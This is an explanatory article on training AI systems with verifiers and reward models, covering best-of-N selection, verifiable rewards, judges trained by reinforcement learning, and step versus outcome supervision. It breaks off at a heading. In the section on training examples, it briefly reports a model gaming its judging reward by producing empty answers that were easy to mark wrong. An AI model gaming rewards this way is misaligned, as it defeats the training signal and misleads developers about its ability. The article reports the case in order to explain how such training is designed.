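# Training AI systems with supervisors that judge whether their outputs are correct

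## What does it mean to supervise an AI system by judging its outputs?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what they know during pretraining, when they learn to imitate a very large body of text by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). A pretrained model can attempt to solve a mathematics problem or write a computer program, but many of its attempts are wrong. Supervision by judging outputs is a way to improve it. The model produces an answer, a supervisor judges whether the answer is correct, and the verdict affects what happens next.

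The *generator* is the system that produces answers, and the *supervisor* is the person, program or other model that judges them. An automatic supervisor is called a *verifier*. Developers can use the supervisor's verdicts to pick one answer out of many, to change the generator itself, or to train the generator to attach suitable confidence levels to its answers.

### One problem, three uses

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. One of them is to work out how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen in a week and sixteen people share them equally. Beth bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

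Suppose a generator attempts the problem eight times, writing out its working each time. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Five give the answer 6. Of the other three, one stops at 96, one doesn't convert dozens into cookies and gets a half, and one leaves out the "two" in "two dozen" and gets 3.

The supervisor scores all eight attempts, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-N* selection, and here N is eight. A new question from a user doesn't come with a reference answer, so the supervisor has to judge without one. Cobbe and colleagues trained such a supervisor, a model that estimated the probability that a proposed solution to a problem was correct. With 100 attempts per problem, selection raised performance about as much as making the generator thirty times larger, but it helped only when the set of training problems was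 large enough.

Selection does not change the generator. To change it, developers mostly use *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. Each of the eight attempts receives a number called the *reward*, which here is 1 if the final answer matches the *answer key* (the reference answer, 6) and 0 if it does not. Five attempts earn 1 and three earn 0, so the average is 0.625. The training procedure then adjusts the generator's internal parameters so that the token choices in the five above-average attempts become slightly more probable, and those in the other three slightly less. Each adjustment has little effect, but over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to end in correct answers, such as converting dozens before dividing, become more common. Algorithms differ in how they compute the size of each adjustment, but they share a limitation, which is that the generator has to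 produce a correct solution by itself. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average, and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

A simpler way to change the generator is to train it only on the solutions the supervisor accepts, treating them as correct examples. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of supervisors that are themselves trained models, lists this filtering of training data as one of their main applications, along with selection and reinforcement learning.

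Verdicts can also train a generator to state its confidence accurately. Suppose it answers "6" and says it is 90% sure. Checking that figure takes many verdicts, because about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. This match between stated confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. A common penalty for training it is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the right answer is 6, the penalty for "6, 90% sure" is 0.01. The penalty for "3, 90% sure" is 0.81, while for "3, 60% sure" it is only 0.36. Imitating correct solutions does not reliably produce calibration. Cobbe and colleagues found that a generator trained too many times on the same worked solutions became overconfident, and that its attempts covered fewer of the possible solutions.

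### People, programs and models as supervisors

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the standard early example of human supervision, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to indicate which they preferred. The system needed far more practice than people could watch, so a second model learned to predict the contractors' choices and supplied the reward in their place. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. They chose the behaviour they preferred rather than judging whether an answer was right.

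The supervisor can be a program. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post by Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, describes an example that uses software tests. An AI agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes one feature without breaking the rest. The generator then tries to rebuild the feature. The feature's tests determine the reward, so no person needs to read the code.

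A trained model can judge outputs when no test exists. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier gave only a probability that a solution was correct. A newer kind, the *AI judge*, is a language model that usually writes an assessment before its verdict. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the judge receives a problem and a proposed solution, reasons through the solution in writing, and then rules it correct or incorrect.

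Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off between using programs and trained models as supervisors. A program gives an unambiguous result, but it needs a problem that already has a reference solution or a specification, and it usually returns only a pass or a fail at the end. A trained model can judge new questions in areas without an answer key, but its judgement is approximate. The survey finds that the accuracy of most such models can fall sharply when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the solutions changes.

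### Judging compared with demonstrating

The older way to teach a generator is to show it the right answer. For Beth's cookies, a teacher would write out the solution and train the generator to reproduce it. This requires a teacher who can produce the answer, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Their example is a robot with many joints and a non-human body, which no person could steer through the desired motion. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human comparisons, although it was unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand.

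A demonstration carries more information than a verdict of right or wrong. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that next-token prediction gives a model a token's worth of information to learn from at a time. A verdict carries at most one bit, however long the answer, and doesn't show where the mistake is. Cursor reports that a single attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one call to a non-existent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. The advantage of a verdict is that it concerns the generator's own attempts, and so the errors that generator makes.

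### Why judging can be easier than producing

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by hand, trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, has to rule out twenty-two primes before reaching 83. But checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference is much greater for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in any practical time.

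*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this computational gap from two others that are often given the same name. One is the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when a person cannot remember a name but can pick it from a list. The other is in matters of taste, where language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. The computational gap relates to the P versus NP question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved this, nor that factorisation is hard. Since the three gaps have different causes, a model that checks calculations well may not be a good judge of facts or prose.

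*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that several models made to find answers to difficult research questions and to check proposed answers. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and the difference was larger on harder tasks. However, tool calls only measure effort, and a check that takes few calls can still be inaccurate.

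Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* wrongly gives multiplying two large matrices as another case where checking takes as much work as solving. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have had a test, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, that multiplies both sides by a random vector and catches a wrong product with high probability, using a fraction of the computation. So whether a task is easy to check depends partly on whether anyone has found a clever way to check it.

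A long proof with one subtle gap is harder to judge. One bad step among several hundred invalidates the proof. The writer only had to overlook that step, but the reader has to check every step, and a reader who finds no error cannot tell whether the proof is sound or they missed the flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and the error went unnoticed until Percy Heawood found it eleven years later. Checking a proof is still easier than discovering a correct one, but a supervisor also has to judge wrong outputs that look right, and those can take very little effort to produce.

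People can often make checking easier by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Once somebody has solved Beth's problem and put the answer in a key, a supervisor can judge any number of attempts by comparing each one with 6.

Wei concludes from such cases that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he calls this the "verifier's law". His conditions are that people agree on what counts as a good solution, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the checks have little noise, and a score can rank solutions by quality. As evidence, he notes that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks (standard test sets), and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also remarks that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle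 to become popular, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. It is plausible that easier verification makes training easier, but nobody has measured whether the two are proportional, as Wei's wording claims.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A supervisor can accept an incorrect output, a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, a *false negative*. Both happen even with problems as simple as Beth's. A generator might write "4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6 cookies". A check of the final answer accepts this despite the nonsensical reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier's training data included solutions like this labeled as correct. They also estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. If the answer key is wrong, the check rejects a correct solution.

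The following invented figures show how a supervisor might judge 100 answers, of which 60 are in fact correct.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepts | 54 | 8 (false positives) | 62 |
| Supervisor rejects | 6 (false negatives) | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the supervisor accepts, 54 of 60, or 90%. The *false negative rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, the remaining 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, 8 of 40, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 54 of 62, or 87%.

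Precision depends on the generator as well as on the supervisor. Give the same supervisor, with the same error rates, harder problems on which only 10 answers in 100 are correct. It accepts 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones, so precision drops to 9 in 27, or 33%. Two thirds of what it now approves is wrong, although it judges no worse than before. For this reason a single accuracy figure for a supervisor means little without the difficulty of the problems behind it. (A measure called J, one minus both error rates, does not shift with difficulty in this way; here it is 0.7 in both cases.)

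### From human comparisons to verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful and polite. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to judge correctness instead of preference, and used it to select answers without changing the model that generated them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which released a family of openly documented language models, added a final training stage called "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", in which the reward came from an automatic check of correctness instead of a model of human preference. The term has since widened, and Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, applies it to rewards from mathematics, code, formal proofs, tools and the environments in which AI agents act.

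DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed in 2025 how much a model could learn from such rewards. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on demonstrations. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. During training, it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, but it also mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples.

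The share of computing that goes into this kind of training has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million processor hours of training, of which 5,000, or about 0.2%, came after pretraining, although the model also drew on reasoning from the separately trained R1 series. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using more than 10% as much computing after pretraining as during it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that this later training used more computing than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor states that additional training and reinforcement learning together used 85% of the computing. These are Cursor's figures about its own products, and it built Composer 2.5 on an open model from another firm, Moonshot, so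 its division of computing may not resemble that of a developer that trains a model from scratch.

Other evidence points the same way but is less precise. Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers one supplier's orders, not how laboratories divide their computing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) further complicates the accounting because its developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then replaced the usual mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others.

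*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used experiments to estimate what share of a fixed computing budget should go to reinforcement learning for the best results. The best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the study did not measure whether the rise continues at that scale.

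## How is a model trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones?

A model learns to judge answers from examples labeled correct or incorrect. For school arithmetic, researchers can label hundreds of thousands of examples using an answer key. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on examples labeled this way. Later designs changed what the model outputs and how it learns, but many still get their examples in much the same way.

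### The scoring verifier

Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on worked solutions to 7,500 problems. They stopped after two passes through these solutions to keep the generator's own attempts varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all. A program labelled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

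The verifier was a second GPT-3 model with a small addition that turned one of its outputs into a score, r, for how probable it was that the solution was correct. Training adjusted the model to reduce its average *loss*, the penalty for differing from the label y:

loss = (r − y)²

This loss is the Brier score again, applied to a judge instead of a generator, and its average is lowest when the judge's probabilities are accurate. If 70% of a group of similar-looking solutions are correct, the average loss on them is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is smallest at r = 0.7.

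Many later verifiers use *cross-entropy* instead, which is −ln r for a correct solution and −ln(1 − r) for an incorrect one. It is also minimized at 0.7 in this example, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. A score of 0.999 on a wrong solution gives a loss of 0.998 under squared error and 6.9 under cross-entropy. Cobbe and colleagues tried both and found a negligible difference.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict, after every token of a solution, whether the finished solution would be labelled correct. This was harder to learn than scoring only the finished solution, and took longer, but the resulting verifier was more accurate. The verifier that scored only finished solutions soon began to overfit. They suspected that scoring throughout pushed the model to attend to the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

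A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size choosing among 100 candidates slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator without a verifier, which is the thirtyfold gain mentioned earlier. Performance rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then fell, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

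### Reward models trained on human comparisons

For a request such as "explain this contract to me", no key exists, so developers ask people which of two answers is better. The usual way to turn such comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A *reward model* gives each answer a score, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

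P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts a 0.82 probability that the person will choose A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice, so it is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. The adjustment is therefore about four and a half times as large if the person chose B. Christiano and colleagues fitted their model of the contractors' choices this way.

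The formula contains no term for correctness. Suppose one solution to Beth's problem is neatly laid out but gives the wrong answer, 3, while another is just the line "96 ÷ 16 = 6". If 60 of 100 people choose the neat one, the best-fitting model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A thousand more comparisons from similar people would make that estimate more precise, but the wrong answer would still score higher. If people check the arithmetic, they choose the short solution, and the model scores that one higher instead. How closely preference follows correctness therefore depends on whether people can and do check the answers.

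Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the model's predictions. No particular score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones, and when both answers in a pair are wrong, one still wins. Developers can instead use an answer key to pick the winner of each pair. The scores then reflect correctness, but they still provide no threshold for rejecting every candidate. *CompassVerifier* (2025) accordingly treats judging an answer against a known correct one as a separate task from scoring or comparing answers without one.

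### Writing an assessment before the verdict

A scoring verifier reads a solution and outputs a number, with no opportunity to work anything out first. In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces his $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The problem asks how much he saves, and the answer is $34. A scoring verifier gave 0.999 to a generated solution that answered $42 because it took $10 as the normal price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, making the bundle $8 instead of $16.

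Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a verifier to write out a check of each step first. It noticed the missing $8 and gave the same solution 0.0015. (They picked the example to show the difference, and on others the gap was smaller.)

Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, instead of people, to write the very large number of assessments that training required. The model first produced 50 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones. It then assessed these solutions step by step, comparing each one with a correct solution. The researchers discarded every assessment whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. This filter would have been weak without the correct solution, because a model that guesses between "right" and "wrong" gets half its verdicts right, and those worthless assessments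 would pass. The researchers then trained smaller models to reproduce the remaining assessments token by token. These models were given only the problem and the solution to be assessed, as they would be in use.

Each assessment ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability the model gives "Yes" as the next token. Zhang and colleagues usually had the verifier write 32 assessments of each solution and averaged the scores.

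The best-known result in "Generative Verifiers" is a rise from 73% to 93.4% of GSM8K problems solved, but this compares choosing among several answers with taking a single answer. Any good verifier would supply much of that gain. Compared with a scoring verifier, the paper's verifier improved results by 0.5 percentage points on elementary mathematics (90.6% to 91.1%) and 3.5 points on abstract algebra (50% to 53.5%). On harder competition problems, it needed 6.4 times fewer candidates to match the scoring verifier's result with 32. It did not use 6.4 times less computation, because each candidate needed 32 written assessments instead of one quick reading. On college mathematics, one assessment per candidate was enough to beat the scoring verifier.

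Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately. It did about as well as the scoring verifier or slightly better, so most of the gain came from writing the assessment. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that verifiers that write assessments generally judge better, but take more compute to run and are harder to train.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

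A verifier trained to imitate written assessments also learns to repeat their mistakes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example assessments, because the reward depends only on whether the verifier's verdict is right. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) used it to train a verifier for competition mathematics.

Shi and Jin collected problems with known answers from competition websites and had an openly available reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solve each one 16 times. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. They then removed the model's long private reasoning from each solution and kept the summary. The judge, a model that could already reason at length, received a problem and a summary, reasoned for as long as it needed, and ended with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The judge's reward was +1 if its verdict matched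 the label and −1 if it did not.

As training went on, the judge wrote longer responses and became more accurate. It followed the steps of a solution in order and also worked backwards, for example by substituting a result into the original conditions. On solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model without this training, reached 80.9%. Taking a majority vote over 64 verdicts per solution raised the trained judge's accuracy to 97.5%.

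Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the judge to keep, so its score there probably slightly overstates its accuracy. AIME 2025 was a more reliable test, and the judge reached 96.0% on it with repeated votes. The generator's success rate on that competition was 54.2%, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right only about that often.

The judge was also 90.1% accurate on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% accurate on those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had produced its training data. These figures are harder to interpret, because both generators solve most of the problems, so a judge that accepted every solution would also score well. Experts checked the judge's verdicts on ten olympiad proofs, a kind of problem absent from its training, and agreed with its verdicts on both correct proofs and seven of the eight flawed ones. Ten proofs are too few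 to estimate its accuracy reliably, and Shi and Jin had left out geometry because the generator was poor at it.

*J1* (2025) extends the method to everyday requests that have no answer key. Its judge learns from synthetic pairs of answers in which one is treated as better. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, so the training also rewards it for giving the same verdict when the order changes. The trained judge outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at judging answers to such requests, but DeepSeek-R1 was better on questions with a definite solution.

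Training a model to solve problems might be expected to make it a better judge as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared the two kinds of training in models of three sizes. One copy of each model earned reward for solving mathematics problems, and another only for judging its own solutions correctly. Both then judged solutions by a different model, with these accuracies:

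| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's judging to a corresponding degree. Results from their two smaller models support this, but the largest judged almost equally well whether it was trained to solve or to judge, and they did not test larger models. Liu and colleagues report that models that reason better also tend to judge better. It seems likely that the two skills share a basis and that small models gain more from practising judging directly.

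### Combining repeated verdicts

A judge that writes its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same solution, since it chooses its words partly at random. Averaging or majority voting over several verdicts reduces this randomness, but helps only when the judge is right more often than wrong about that solution. If a long proof has a subtle flaw, the judge may miss it most of the time.

The following invented figures are for a judge that finds the flaw in a flawed proof 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time, assuming its errors are independent from one pass to the next.

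| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 40% | 2% |
| Majority of five passes | 32% | under 0.01% |
| Any one of five passes objects | 92% | 10% |

Voting makes this judge worse at finding flaws, but it would help a judge that found the flaw 80% of the time in a single pass. A majority of five passes would then find it 94% of the time, which helps explain why voting worked for Shi and Jin's judge.

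In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested rejecting a proof as soon as any pass finds an error. Results on their olympiad-level proofs kept improving with more passes under this rule, while majority voting made almost no difference. In their most efficient version, the judge reads the whole proof, then examines each half, then each quarter. It stops at the first error, so an obviously bad proof takes one pass and a proof with no detected errors takes seven.

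On 1,000 proofs graded by people, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct ones and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones when it checked each proof once. With the three-level check, it rejected 81.6% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 85.0% of the correct ones. J, which accounts for both kinds of error, rose from about 0.58 to 0.67. Some of the extra rejections were also justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a supposedly correct proof, and in ten of them it had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, found such an error in only one of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were baseless. This stricter check therefore suits judges whose objections are usually sound.

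The computation required limits all of these methods. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes and checks proofs, runs 64 separate checks on every candidate proof. Repeating a check also can't remove errors that the judge makes every time. Shi and Jin found that their judge stopped improving after enough votes, and they attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model.

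Shi and Jin also use the name "Pessimistic Verification", but for a method of choosing among answers. It groups solutions by their final answer, averages the verdicts in each group, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for groups with fewer solutions. Suppose the judge gives four verdicts on each of eight solutions to Beth's problem. Five solutions end in 6, and the judge accepts them in 19 of 20 verdicts, an average of 0.95. One ends in 3, and the judge accepts it all four times, an average of 1. A plain average would select 3, but with the penalty Shi and Jin used, the scores become 0.933 for 6 and 0.931 for 3, so the method selects 6.

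### What the training examples teach

If nine in ten training solutions are correct, a verifier can reach 90% accuracy by accepting every solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Chen and colleagues had to balance every batch because their model's own answers were mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. *CoVerRL* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that balancing the examples works like training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones.

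A verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions gives scores that are too high if most of the solutions it later judges are incorrect. When half of all solutions are correct, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a solution is correct are nine to one. If only one in ten is correct in use, and the solutions otherwise resemble those in training, the odds shrink by a factor of nine and the real probability is 50%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so best-of-N still picks the same solution, but a fixed threshold for acceptance would let through far more errors than expected.

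The training examples also need to include both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. Shi and Jin dropped problems that the generator always solved or never solved, because a judge can get these right by recognising whether the problem is easy or hard, without looking for a mistake. When they left such problems in, the judge was less accurate, and the gap widened as training went on. This suggests that a judge learns most from wrong solutions when it also sees correct solutions to the same problems. Nearly correct solutions, such as the one that overlooked "each", seem especially useful, but Shi and Jin did not vary how close the wrong solutions were to being correct.

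Incorrect labels can also teach a verifier to reject correct solutions. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a labeling rule that fails to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues guarded against incorrect labels by leaving out solutions where most of the written assessments disagreed with the automatic check.

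A verifier learns to recognize the kinds of mistakes in its training examples, so those examples should contain the mistakes its generator makes. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they started the verifier from a copy of the generator. If the generator is also being trained, its mistakes change, and examples collected at the start go out of date. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used the model's current answers. *$V_1$* (2026) does too, and it trains one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. When both solutions in a pair were wrong, the model could get the reward for judging by producing empty answers that were easy to identify as wrong. *$V_1$* therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct solution.

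Training a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution may take more data than is practical to collect. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed for a low error rate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers, so doubling the candidates raises it only slightly. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that ruling out these false positives entirely can require examples in proportion to the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates doubles the examples needed. This is a worst-case result, and particular subjects may be easier, but it gives developers a reason to aim for a low false positive rate rather than zero.

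## Is it better to judge each step or only the final answer?

The program that labelled solutions for Cobbe and colleagues compared final answers and ignored the reasoning. Suppose a generator solves Beth's cookie problem in three steps:

1. Two dozen is 2 × 12 = 24 cookies.
2. Four batches make 4 × 24 = 86 cookies.
3. Each person gets 86 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies.

The multiplication in step 2 and the division in step 3 are both wrong, but the errors cancel out. A check against the answer key accepts the solution, and training on that result makes both errors slightly more likely. If the generator had divided correctly, it would have got 5.375 and the check would have rejected the solution. Training would then have made all three steps less likely, even though only the multiplication was wrong.

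*Outcome supervision* judges only the final answer. *Process supervision* judges each step, so it would accept step 1 and reject step 2 whatever the final answer was. Researchers call a model trained to judge steps a *process reward model*, but *step verifier* is a plainer name. An *outcome verifier*, like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, is a model trained on final-answer labels.

### Two early comparisons

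Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate people's worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which supervises every step. They trained a second version on its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times and returned its most common answer. Their error rates were similar, at 22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second.

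The reasoning behind their correct answers differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitator's and 19.8% of the other version's. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The other version reached the correct answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

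Uesato and colleagues also trained both kinds of verifier and used each to choose among the imitator's attempts. Final answers were wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome verifier and 14.1% with the step verifier. Both also greatly reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning, to 4.4% and 3.5%, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The outcome verifier had learned only from final answers, but its scores partway through a solution agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to learn to recognise a sound step than to work out the final answer. They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

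*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The team built its verifiers from GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to create the PRM800K dataset. When choosing among many attempts at each of 500 held-out problems, the step verifier picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, while the outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts at each, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

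These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using their large step verifier in place of human labellers. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: with the large verifier's judgment of each step, with its single verdict on each solution, and with the answer key. Step labels produced the best small verifier at every training set size. Single verdicts did better than the answer key, probably because the large verifier rejected some solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. So step labels seem to help both by removing credit for lucky answers and by locating the mistake.

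Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind mainly to scale. The DeepMind team trained its step verifier on 1,560 labelled solutions, and in the OpenAI experiments, too, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. The DeepMind team also started its step verifier from a copy of the outcome verifier, which probably made the two more alike.

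Problem difficulty also seems to matter. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had both kinds of verifier choose among 256 attempts by the same generator. The step verifier was ahead by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K (93.2% to 91.8%) and by 4.1 points on the harder MATH benchmark (44.5% to 40.4%). They suggest that GSM8K solutions have too few steps for step labels to add much.

### How steps get their labels

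Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the work the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. The team mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the small-scale experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

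People also disagree about which steps are wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the solution. They discarded about 20% of the resulting data because the annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous.

Wang and colleagues replaced people with a second model, the *completer*. It takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. A "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach it, so a step gets 0.375 if three of eight succeed.

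A continuation measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. After "4 × 24 = 86", a completer might notice the slip and repair it, and the wrong step would get a good label. On a hard problem, the completer might fail every time after a perfectly sound step. Suppose it reaches the right answer 10% of the time after a certain wrong step, and 20% of the time after a certain correct step in a harder problem. If the continuations are independent, hard labels are wrong this often:

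| Continuations per step | Wrong step labelled good | Correct step labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 57% | 17% |
| 16 | 81% | 3% |

More continuations therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared hard labels with human judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, and the researchers attributed this decline to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgements as the number of continuations increased, but verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

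Labelling a ten-step solution this way with eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by searching for the first error. If continuations from the middle of a solution succeed, the error probably comes later, and if they all fail, it probably comes earlier. Repeatedly halving the part left to search finds the error in three or four tests instead of ten. The method produced over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

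Wang and colleagues trained a verifier on automatic labels, and it was better at choosing among a LLaMA model's solutions than a verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models similar to that LLaMA model, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. The automatic labels were therefore not necessarily more accurate.

### From step scores to a single score

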